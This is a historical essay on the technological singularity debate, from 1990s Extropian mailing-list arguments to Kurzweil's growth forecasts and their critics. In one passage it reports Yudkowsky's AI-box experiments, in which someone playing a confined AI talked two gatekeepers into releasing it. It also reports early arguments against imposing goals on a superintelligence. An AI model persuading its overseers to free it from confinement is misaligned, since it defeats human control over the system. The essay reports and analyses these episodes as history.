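Peter McCluskey, another subscriber, agreed that the idea was a powerful motivator. McCluskey wrote that the more sudden the change, the easier it was to imagine one person making the difference between friendly machines and hostile ones. In a reply of 5 December, Sandberg (1996) guessed that 95% of people would instead reason that individuals who can change the whole future can also ruin it, and would be frightened and ask politicians to prevent it.

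McCluskey did admit to growing complacent about cryonics research. Eugene Leitl (1996) replied that the harm was already done. He argued that the singularity was not certain, that growth could level off and delay it indefinitely, and that people would still be dying with no decent way to preserve them. Paul Wakfer (1996), a campaigner for cryonics, agreed and pointed out that nobody had shown that any patient frozen by the methods of the day would come back with their mind intact.

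Posters in the thread also discussed what the superhuman minds, or "Powers", would want. Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently smart Power would question its goals and start searching for the meaning of life. Hara Ra (1996) replied that the discussion became theology if "God" was substituted for "Powers". Damien Sullivan, in another reply, asked whose life the meaning belonged to, since he saw the meaning of a chicken's life as feeding him.

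In August 1997, Yudkowsky conceded the point about passivity in a post titled *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*. A professor who was breeding more efficient chickens had read "Staring into the Singularity", liked it, and said he might retire because everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky talked him out of it by arguing that feeding more people would help bring about the singularity. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not understand what had happened and asked the list how to present the idea without repeating the error.

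One professor's reaction does not establish Sandberg's 95%, and McCluskey had reacted in the opposite way. They differed because the professor took the outcome as settled, so his own work seemed pointless, while McCluskey thought that the singularity could go well or badly and that a single person might affect which. Being certain that an event is coming gives people no reason to work for it unless they can change when it happens or how it turns out, and the singularitarians first tried to change when it would happen.

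Members who expected the singularity kept using the religious comparison. In 1998 More wrote that the idea joined technological excitement to "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and said he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Joseph Sterlynne (2000), in *RE: The end of Apocalypses?*, granted that the idea had many qualities of a classic apocalypse and that all believers say their own is the real one. "But we probably really are right", Sterlynne continued, then retreated to claiming that they at least had a chance of being right.

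### Recursive Moore's law

"Staring into the Singularity" owed much of its influence to its first few lines, which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, was still reposting nine years later. They run as follows:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Researchers bring this about, so speed doubles every two years of work.
3. Once AIs do the research, speed doubles every two subjective years of work, meaning two years as the AIs experience them.
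4. Faster chips make the AIs think faster, so two subjective years take two calendar years at first, then one year, then six months, then three.

All the doublings together take four years, as in Solomonoff's 1985 model. Yudkowsky estimated that computers would match the human brain in about 2035 at the existing rate of progress, so their speed would become infinite in about 2039. He called this estimate pessimistic because it counted only faster thinking, not better thinking.

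The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each takes r times as much work as the one before. The researchers' speed doubles each time, so the calendar time for each doubling is r/2 times the last:

time for doubling number n = 2 × (r/2)ⁿ⁻¹ years

If r is below 2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and all the doublings together take 4/(2 − r) years. Yudkowsky's case is r = 1, and the table shows what happens for other values. Ten doublings make a computer about a thousand times faster.

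| r | First four doublings (years) | Ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | never |
| 2.2 | 2, 2.2, 2.4, 2.7 | 32 years | never |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 227 years | never |

At r = 2, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so growth is exponential, following the same Moore's law as before. When r is above 2, growth is slower than exponential but never stops. At r = 4, speed rises linearly. An explosion therefore requires researchers' speed to increase faster than the difficulty of their problems.

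A second assumption is that all the work speeds up. More objected in 1998 that a very fast mind would still have to conduct experiments and wait for the results. Suppose that a tenth of the original two years, about ten weeks, is spent building and testing chips, and that faster thinking can't shorten this. With r = 1, the doublings then take 2 years, 1.1 years, 0.65 years and so on, approaching 0.2 years. Growth no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but it approaches five doublings a year, or about 32-fold annually, which most people would probably still call a singularity.

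As soon as Yudkowsky posted a short version of the argument, Leitl (1996) disputed its first line in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He denied that computer power was doubling every two years, writing, "We're in the saturation zone already." He said that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. His old home computer had started in about a second, while his new one needed much more setup before he could work. He expected computer power to jump when computers with many processors became common, then stop rising at the limits of chip printing until nanotechnology arrived.

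He was wrong that growth had saturated, but right that further gains would come from many processors working in parallel. Today's AI systems run this way, and slow memory still limits them. His complaint about startup times also shows that faster chips don't necessarily make a computer proportionately more useful. Yudkowsky's argument requires that they do, because slow software on fast chips would not shorten anyone's research.

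### The debate of September 1998

Two years later Robin Hanson, then at Berkeley, tried to examine the idea more rigorously than the list had. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he asked 34 people for comments and 13 responded. Vinge replied to them, and anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

Hanson called Yudkowsky's opening the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, then tried to find a version of it that fitted history. In one version, the computing done by all of humanity drives progress, but the world's population had tripled since 1930 and hardware was not doubling three times as fast. In another, only the people designing hardware count, but doubling times had not shortened in proportion to their numbers either. He thought that doubling the number of chip researchers the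 next year would not halve the doubling time, and he asked whether anyone had figures.

His reason was that researchers solve the easiest problems first, so the work gets harder as they get better at it. For decades, computers had made engineers much "smarter" without accelerating Moore's law. Sullivan argued similarly that engineers already used each chip to design the next, and that this loop had produced exponential growth. He saw no reason why it should become explosive.

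This is strong evidence that r is above 1, contrary to the assumption in Yudkowsky's opening, but not that it is above 2. Suppose engineers kept the doubling time at two years only by putting in 40% more effort for each doubling than for the last. Then r would be 1.4, and AI researchers whose speed doubled each time would still complete the series of doublings in under seven years. To rule out the explosion from history, Hanson would have needed to show that effort had doubled with every doubling of speed, and neither side produced the numbers. His thought experiment about extra researchers also overlooks that a larger staff duplicates work and has to coordinate, while one researcher who thinks twice as fast avoids both problems.

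In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave up the scenario. He said that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument, and that it "does not describe a plausible situation" because nothing justified an endless run of doublings. He kept the general claim that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made. That claim is true for every value of r in the table, including those for which progress slows down.

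He then offered a different reason for belief, one that readers could not yet check against data as they could a growth curve. "Why do I believe the Singularity will happen?" he wrote. "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could build an intelligence of transhuman ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

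A decade later Yudkowsky conceded more of Hanson's point about tools. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) he imagined giving engineers at the chipmaker Intel much slower or much faster desk computers. He expected the doubling time in Moore's law to change by perhaps a month, because computer speed was not the engineers' main constraint. This argument still allows for an intelligence explosion when the engineers themselves are programs, but it means we can learn little about one from the history of Moore's law.

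### What Vinge would bet on

Vinge's position was looser than his admirers and critics had supposed. He reduced it to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technology kept advancing for a few more years, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than any progress before. He treated his views on how soon it would arrive and how fast things would then move as separate opinions. Hanson conceded, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had hoped to test a specific theory, but as he now read Vinge, "singularity" meant little more than that big changes would follow superhuman minds.

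Vinge had written that the singularity would happen if it could. When pressed for odds, he called betting "really foolish" but ranked the possibilities. He put a very hard takeoff first, arising from many small connected systems. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. The gradual enhancement of human intelligence tied for third with a gentle merging of people and machines into one large organism.

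Vinge had described how the singularity might fail to happen. In his "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which he offered as a possibility, not a principle, the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware power doubled every two years, software would then improve by the same fixed amount every two years, which is linear rather than exponential growth. He thought the counterpoint would probably hold if programmers went on specifying every step. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods for very large systems, he thought the singularity was likelier, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms.

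His timing was early, but neural networks, which engineers train rather than program step by step, are close to what he described. His was one of the few early forecasts of the singularity that named a sign to look for beforehand, and the outcome supported the believers.

Several commentators objected more to Vinge's claim that the world after the singularity was unknowable. Finney used the familiar comparison of people with insects. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it successfully predicts that a large animal may be dangerous. People might understand posthumans in the same limited but useful way. Bostrom went further, arguing that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it a good one. Vinge still favoured strong unknowability but said he found the "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible.

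### The singularitarians organise

Mark Plus, an Extropian, introduced the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky turned it into a name for activists. On 5 April 1999 he announced a new mailing list for them in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), with the aim of bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible". He described the Extropians, its parent list, as people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock" and listed three repeated complaints about them: they said too little about what to do now, nobody talking had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor.

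Yudkowsky's remedy was to restrict the membership and the subjects. Applicants had to send in a proposed first post or show what they could offer. He thought singularitarians had plenty of brains and too little money, so he would relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who was mildly interested. A member could publish an article, someone could respond and the author could answer, but the exchange had to stop there. Anyone who wanted to write "Singularitarians think" needed at least 80% support in a vote. The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and whether a future was desirable in principle. People who wanted to discuss those subjects were to go back to the Extropians.

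Two documents introduced the group to outsiders. *The Singularitarian Principles*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2000, defines a singularitarian as a friend of the singularity and not of singularitarianism. Its stated purposes include making the community more cohesive and shaping its members. Worley's FAQ for newcomers described the singularity as a turning point in the history of the universe and said that nobody was really sure what life would be like afterwards. For further reading it recommended Vinge, Yudkowsky and the critical discussion that Hanson had organised, which suggests that the group was not trying to shield recruits from doubt.

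*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed reaching the Singularity by building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. Volunteers would build the core as open-source software. Companies would then adopt it to find errors in programs and cut the cost of writing them, and their spending would pay for better AI. A nonprofit Singularity Institute would raise money, mostly from rich donors in Silicon Valley, and eventually rent supercomputers to run the finished program.

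Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology. He thought a war fought with self-copying molecular machines was the most likely cause of human extinction, and that only a superhuman mind could reliably prevent it. "To win, we need to create an AI", he wrote in the plan. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He was also ready to oppose regulation of AI, evade it if it passed, and move the project to Australia or China if American law became too inconvenient.

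The plan was right that programming would be a large market for AI, although this happened in the 2020s and with neural networks instead of a hand-built architecture. Its argument for haste was wrong, because molecular weapons did not arrive by 2010 and still do not exist. Anyone who met the deadline would have rushed out a dangerous technology to protect against these weapons.

Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. He soon marked much of the plan as obsolete. He now thought a seed AI would take fewer resources than he had supposed, so the institute would skip the open-source project and the new industry and rely on a small private team.

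### The dates they gave

These are some of the dates that people on the lists stated in writing.

| Who, and when | Date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Computers match the brain in about 2035 | Still open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence by about 2033 | Still open |
| Damien Broderick, 1998 | Around 2050, perhaps as early as 2020 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Target of 2005, best guess 2005–2030 | Target missed, guess still open |
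| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Target of 2010, preferably 2005 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, January 2002 | 2005–2020, likelier 2008–2015 | Missed |

Bostrom's date comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which combined estimates of the brain's computing power with hardware trends. He thought Moore's law could justify predicting further doublings in processor speed for only about another fifteen years, until 2012. Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, reported what he took to be the view of several scientists.

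Yudkowsky distinguished targets from predictions, and he had printed "Singularity 2005" on T-shirts as a target. Missing a target refutes nothing by itself, but the range he gave in 2002 was a forecast, and it failed. In 1996 he had extended a hardware trend and arrived at 2035. By 2002, with an institute and a design of his own, he expected the event about twenty years sooner. All the dates that have failed are his, and all depended more on his confidence in a project than on a growth curve. Bad extrapolation of an exponential did not cause these failures, though six entries are far too few for a statistical test and an open date may still turn out to be wrong.

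### From haste to safety

The case for speed had always depended on a belief about ethics. In his contribution to the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky warned that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity, and that if it came to "Us or Them", he was with Them. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what is truly good, more likely to act on it and more able to bring it about. If it exterminated humanity, he believed, it would have reasons that its victims would accept if they were equally intelligent. He therefore argued that programmers should not impose goals on an AI, because the meaning of a goal such as "serve humans" could change disastrously.

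He acknowledged that the argument assumed moral questions have true answers, and wrote that if they do not, he could be "suicidally wrong". In the same debate, Bostrom challenged a different step. He argued that a superintelligence would not necessarily have a human psychology, so it need not revolt against its goals in favour of worthier ones. In principle, its sole purpose could be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. If its creators made no serious mistake, a superintelligence would have the values they gave it.

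If Bostrom was right, a superintelligence might discover every moral truth and still go on making benches. Its goals would then matter much more than how soon someone built it, and building one quickly with the wrong goals would be the worst possible result. The questions that the Singularitarian charter had referred back to the Extropians became central. Anyone working on them also had to give up the strong version of Vinge's thesis, because nobody can design a mind to be safe while holding that its behaviour is absolutely unpredictable.

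Yudkowsky moved to this position over several years. In 2001 the Singularity Institute published his *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length attempt to explain how programmers could build an AI that would stay benevolent while rewriting itself. In 2004 he proposed that such an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

Much of the discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list Eliezer Yudkowsky had opened in 2000. The name stood for "shock level four". He had ranked ideas about the future by how much they alarm people, from everyday technology at level zero to the singularity at level four, and the list was for people who could discuss the top level calmly. In 2002 he used it to test Vinge's doubt that people could confine a superhuman mind. Two members who were sure they could confine one each agreed to talk with him by text for at least two hours while he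 played the AI. Both let him out. Neither side published the conversations, so nobody else can judge his arguments, but the results do show that two people overestimated their ability to refuse, even against a human.

This change also gave members a better answer to Sandberg's worry than Yudkowsky had given the chicken breeder. If the outcome was open and depended on work that almost nobody was doing, believers had a reason not to sit back, as McCluskey had said in 1996. The belief now demanded more of them, but it was no better supported, because evidence that an AI could have bad goals is not evidence that anyone is about to build one.

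Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That includes "Staring into the Singularity", the Singularitarian charter and the plan. He also dropped the word "singularity", writing on his website that it had acquired unsavoury connotations, that his work had little to do with Moore's law, and that readers should forget the term. In 2006 the Extropy Institute's board closed the institute and declared its mission "essentially completed", though its mailing list continued.

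## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its critics, 1999–2024

While people argued about the singularity on mailing lists, Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to general readers. He had built reading machines for the blind and speech-recognition software before he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He has long expected human-level AI by 2029, and since 2005 he has dated the singularity to 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces his forecasts to the early death of his father, whom he hopes to bring back. That hope is a reason to check his work closely, but his charts could still be right.

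Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the argument in its most compact form. J. R. Molloy copied the whole text to the Extropians list that February, in case it disappeared from the web. With the dates Kurzweil settled on in 2005, the argument runs as follows:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially since about 1900, through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.
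2. Each technology follows an S-curve, but when one nears its limit, engineers move to another, so the overall growth does not level off.
3. The same acceleration runs through biological evolution and human history, because each stage provides better tools for the next.
4. Computers will therefore match the brain's computing power, scientists will copy the brain's methods, and machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029.
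5. In 2045 the machine intelligence that people create in a single year will be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence was in 2005.

Kurzweil also believed that the overall rate of progress was doubling every ten years. At that pace, the 21st century would bring about 15,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. His own estimate was about 20,000 years, apparently because he thought the doubling time was getting shorter too.

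### Double exponential growth

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. He used a logarithmic axis, on which each step up multiplies the speed by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. His points curved upwards instead. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. He called this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. With t as the number of years since 1900, his formula is:

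calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^(t/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

This curve eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential, but unlike a hyperbola, it is finite at every date. Kurzweil accepts that growth will remain finite, and says it will look infinite only to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

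He derived the formula from a model in which computer power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and computers add to that knowledge in proportion to their power. That gives ordinary exponential growth. It is the borderline case in the dispute over recursive Moore's law, where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. He then added spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially as well. If W is knowledge and k is a constant, then

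dW/dt = kNW

and W does grow as a double exponential. Kurzweil made a slip in the algebra, because the solution he printed has the growth rate rising along a straight line, but his conclusion follows from his assumptions.

The model's assumptions do not fit the history of computing. The model makes the growth rate, kN, proportional to spending. Between 1950 and 2000 the computer industry grew from a handful of projects to revenues of about a trillion dollars a year, so the growth rate should have risen more than a thousandfold. In Kurzweil's own formula it did not quite double. The model overestimates the increase because it leaves out diminishing returns to research.

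The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis also disputed the pattern. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he pointed out that the double exponential appears only when Kurzweil divides processor performance by price. Performance and price each follow their own S-curve, and dividing one S-curve by another can give many shapes, including growth slower than an exponential. Performance per dollar is a sensible measure because buyers care about it, but Modis is right that a past rise in its growth rate is no reason to expect further rises.

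The economist William Nordhaus found a simpler explanation for the bend. In a 2007 study of computing since the mid-nineteenth century, he reported a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with much faster growth afterwards. A smooth curve drawn through two straight lines of different steepness bends upwards, so extending it predicts further acceleration even though neither line accelerates.

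Computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially since 2001, but its doubling time has not shortened, which supports Nordhaus. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card for $1,999, or about $1,100 in 2001 money. It performs about 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit operations a second, or 3 × 10¹⁵ of the much cruder 4-bit operations that are enough for some neural networks. Compared with the formula's value for 2001, computing power per dollar has doubled every 15 to 20 months.

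### Do new technologies always take over?

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps of carbon nanotubes, would replace flat chips. He argued that computing would keep growing because each generation of computers helps design the next and markets keep supplying new problems, unlike a population of rabbits in a new habitat, which multiplies until the food runs out. He thought the ultimate limits of matter and energy would not constrain this growth for a century or two.

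Nanotubes did not replace silicon. Computing kept getting cheaper mainly because engineers used more processors in parallel, as Leitl had expected in 1996. Kurzweil was therefore right that growth would continue but wrong about which technology would sustain it. This may support his general point, since he never claimed that a forecaster must know which technology will come next.

Four earlier changes of technology are still a small sample, and Kurzweil picked computing when he already knew it had succeeded. In a book review that LessWrong members discussed in *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, the reviewer suspected him of having "cherry-picked his examples" and left out technologies that broke his law. One commenter objected that this common charge is of little use without specific cases. Passenger aircraft are one such case, since the Boeing 707 cruised at about 600 miles an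 hour in 1958, today's airliners are no faster, and the supersonic Concorde had no successor.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that even a chain of S-curves must level off, because the small curves fit inside a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. He cited Italian railways, which grew in three waves that together form one S-curve. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, added that growth slows between one curve and the next, which gives society time to reorganise. He also took shorter product cycles as a sign that a technology is nearing its limit, whereas Kurzweil would see acceleration. By Modis's table, a worker who loads computers onto trucks and sees the names on the boxes change three times as often as before should conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

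Modis tried to estimate the ceiling from the "knee" of the exponential, although he had objected in 2006 that the knee has no fixed place. He placed it by judgement in three examples (world population, American oil and Moore's law), found that it came at 3% to 28% of the ceiling, and concluded that no trend now at its knee could grow by more than a factor of 100. If his 2006 objection is right, a ceiling calculated this way is arbitrary. He also made forecasts that readers can check.

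| Modis's forecast in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Internet use stops at 72% of Americans and not far above 67% of people in the European Union | About 90% or more in both by 2023 |
| Elsewhere it reaches a ceiling of 33% within ten years, followed by a lull | About 60% by 2022, with no lull |
| Transistors per chip rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s | Nvidia's H100 of 2022 had 26 times as many as Poulson, the Intel chip Modis was awaiting |
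| American economic growth slows progressively from 2013 | 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, against 1.8% from 2000 to 2012 |

Modis was probably right that every physical trend has a ceiling, but all four of his forecasts placed the ceiling too low.

### The milestone chart

Kurzweil relied on a chart of major events to argue that evolution and history accelerate in the same way. Each point's horizontal position shows how many years ago an event occurred, and its height shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so events as far apart as the origin of life and the internet fit on one chart. For example, the list he used dates agriculture to 11,000 years ago and the next event, writing and the wheel, to 4,907 years ago, so agriculture is plotted at 11,000 on the horizontal axis and 6,093 on the vertical axis. The points for 27 events lie close to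 a straight line that falls towards the present.

Kurzweil thought this line showed a single process leading from the first cells to the computer. As Fisher and Severini show, he went on to call the growth of order the "purpose" of technological change and the singularity humanity's "destiny". No trend could establish a purpose, and the chart may not even establish an acceleration, as an invented example shows.

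In a hypothetical village, exactly one thing worth recording has happened every year for 1,400 years. A resident asked for its most important events names eight.

| Event | Years ago | Years until the next on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of the village | 1,400 | 900 |
| Building of the church | 500 | 350 |
| Great fire | 150 | 90 |
| Arrival of the railway | 60 | 40 |
| Flood | 20 | 13 |
| New school | 7 | 4 |
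| Repair of the bridge | 3 | 2 |
| Closure of the shop | 1 | – |

On Kurzweil's axes, the seven events that are followed by another fall almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² (the usual measure of fit) of 0.999 out of a possible 1. But nothing in the village has accelerated. The line appears because the resident remembers recent years in detail and distant centuries only in outline, so a list made in 500 years' time would leave out the bridge.

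The line appears because of how the chart is constructed. An event from 500 years ago cannot be followed by a gap of more than 500 years, so no point can lie above the diagonal. If the list also covers a long period with only one or two events for each power of ten, the gaps cannot be much shorter than the time since each event, so the points stay near the diagonal. Real acceleration would give a similar line, and human invention has surely sped up since the Stone Age, but the chart cannot distinguish acceleration from people remembering more of the recent past. To tell them apart, someone would have to decide in advance what counts as an event and apply that rule equally to every age.

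Kurzweil argued in his defence that fifteen lists from different sources gave the same line. Modis, who had compiled the data, was not persuaded. He had found fourteen lists. One consisted of his own guesses, and another came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, which Modis filled in himself. The other twelve lists had influenced both of these. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" ran from the Big Bang to the present with its own dates. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others. Even fifteen independent lists would not have solved the problem, because all their compilers would have known more about recent times.

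The chart does not measure complexity either. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, explains that he assumed all the milestones were equally important and derived relative values for complexity from that assumption. In effect, this defines greater complexity as a shorter wait for the next milestone, so when Kurzweil says the chart shows complexity rising, he is restating that the gaps get shorter.

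### Korotayev's hyperbola

The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev accepted the milestones and checked the mathematics. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap upside down to get a rate, so that a gap of 50 years becomes one-fiftieth of an event per year. He then searched for the curve and the final date that fitted best:

events per year = 2.054/(2029 − year)

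The curve fitted to Kurzweil's milestone chart, with an R² of 0.999, is a hyperbola, not an exponential, and it goes to infinity in 2029. Korotayev was surprised that Kurzweil had printed a hyperbola a few pages after the chart, to explain what mathematicians mean by a singularity, without noticing that the two curves were the same.

Kurzweil's claim that progress doubles every decade contradicts his own data. At that rate, events would have been 1,024 times as frequent in 2000 as in 1900. The hyperbola gives one event every 63 years in 1900 and one every 14 years in 2000, which makes events only about 4.5 times as frequent.

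Korotayev's date also matches the year in which Kurzweil expects human-level AI, but this is much weaker evidence than it seems. The village list also follows a hyperbola, roughly 1.6 divided by the number of years before the present, and its singularity falls on the day the resident was asked. Any list with the same bias will give a singularity date close to when it was compiled, and Modis compiled his around 2000. Twenty of his 27 milestones are at least 4,900 years old. Moving the singularity by 29 years changes the time between it and each of those milestones by at most 0.6%, so the date depends on the last few entries.

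Korotayev answers the complaint about sources by pointing to a similar series that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled in Moscow, from different material and without knowing of Modis's. It gave a very similar curve. This rules out Modis's choices alone as the cause of the pattern, but not a bias shared by everyone who writes about the past. Korotayev thinks 2029 is more likely to mark a turning point than a burst of progress, with the long acceleration giving way to a slowdown afterward, as Yakovenko found for population.

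### Allen's complexity brake

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, but with computing speed doubling every year or so, that would move his dates by only six or seven years. This tolerance for error is a strength of forecasting from exponentials. But he acknowledged that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and that machines would also need the right software.

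Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this step in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their argument premise by premise. The software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these by 2045, mainly because of what he called the complexity brake. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so their progress slows even as instruments improve. He concluded that a singularity by 2045 would take unforeseeable breakthroughs, and that no law made it inevitable.

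Kurzweil replied the same month. He wrote that individual discoveries are unpredictable, but so are the movements of single molecules in a gas, and physicists can still predict the gas's pressure. He also argued that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome that produces it. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes once repetition is removed, with roughly half of that for the brain, an amount he thought engineers could handle. He denied that software improves slowly, and cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better methods for a factor of 43,000.

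Kurzweil's comparison with a gas assumes what Allen disputed. Physicists can average over molecules because they have an independent theory of how molecules behave, while Kurzweil had only the trend. His argument from the genome is better, but a short set of instructions can be very hard to discover, and carrying out the genome's instructions requires a living cell.

Allen's complexity brake probably does apply to neuroscience, since nobody yet understands the brain well enough to copy it. But AI researchers didn't need to copy it. They trained large neural networks, whose learning procedures take little code, on huge quantities of text. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* had complained that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence, and this turned out to be the main weakness in his case. Another commenter thought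 that few LessWrong members believed in Kurzweil's schedule. Allen can fairly reply that large language models were just the kind of breakthrough nobody had foreseen, though Kurzweil can reply that cheap computing made them possible.

### Szabo on general intelligence

The Extropian Nick Szabo objected in 2011 that exponential growth occurs in particular operations, not in intelligence. Machines had taken over arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting, and each had its own period of rapid growth. Because the modern economy rewards specialisation, he expected specialised programs to beat any general one in the market by a wide margin.

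He doubted that machine learning would change this. He argued that a program can learn only what its training environment represents accurately, and that simulations of the real world are poor. Twenty years of work on programs that evolve solutions had produced about twenty useful inventions, mostly in electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. He also noted that the chatbot Eliza had fooled some people four decades earlier. Computing power had doubled many times since, but the proportion of people who could see through a chatbot had hardly changed.

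Szabo's forecast about specialisation was wrong. One general language model now translates, writes programs and answers legal questions, tasks that companies used to buy separate software for. He underestimated how much a machine could learn from text, which he thought was nearly meaningless to it. His prediction about simulation has been more accurate. He expected the greatest gains where a computer can easily test results, and AI has advanced especially quickly in mathematics and programming.

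His remark about Eliza points to a gap in Kurzweil's first step. A curve of calculations per dollar does not measure how useful each calculation is. Princeton CITP made this point about welfare, arguing that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing has not made people ten billion times happier because each further doubling does less for the things they care about, such as health.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

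Nordhaus turned this objection into a set of measurements in a 2015 paper, later published in an economics journal, on whether the economy was approaching a singularity. He asked whether information technology can replace other inputs, such as human work, or only work alongside them. Suppose a job takes 90 minutes of human work and 10 minutes of computing. Even infinitely fast computers would only shorten it from 100 minutes to 90. If computers can also do the human work, the whole job speeds up as they improve. If they could do this throughout the economy, growth would keep accelerating.

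Such an economy should show signs well before growth explodes, and Nordhaus looked for seven of them, mainly in American data. He found that owners of capital were receiving a rising share of income and that information technology made up a rising share of capital, but the other five signs were absent. Productivity growth and wage growth were not speeding up, for instance, and consumers were not spending a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fell fastest. Even the two trends he found would need roughly a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity, and he concluded that it was not near.

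These are the best tests in the debate over Kurzweil's law, because Nordhaus specified how a singularity would show up in statistics that governments already publish. They show that sixty years of exponential progress in computing had not made the economy accelerate, which is strong evidence against the idea that exponential progress in hardware alone brings a singularity. But his data end before language models. He tested whether computers were already replacing human work across the economy, and the result could change if AI becomes able to do the other 90 minutes.

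### How the predictions scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of the 2009 predictions and counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, was not satisfied with the existing ratings and recruited volunteers through LessWrong to grade the predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group graded them through Youtopia, a website for volunteers. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the assessment for the 2019 predictions.

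| Predictions for | Graders | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil, 147 predictions | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine LessWrong volunteers, 172 predictions | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers, same list | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers, 105 predictions | Under half | Over half were plainly false |

The volunteers' figures are shares of all their grades, and the remaining grades were undecided. Vague wording explains part of the gap. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers would be "commonly" embedded in clothing and jewellery. A grader who counts a few products on sale as enough will mark this true, while one who takes "commonly" literally will mark it false. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* adds that he dismissed experts' objections to his timetable, confident that Moore's law would overcome any obstacle.

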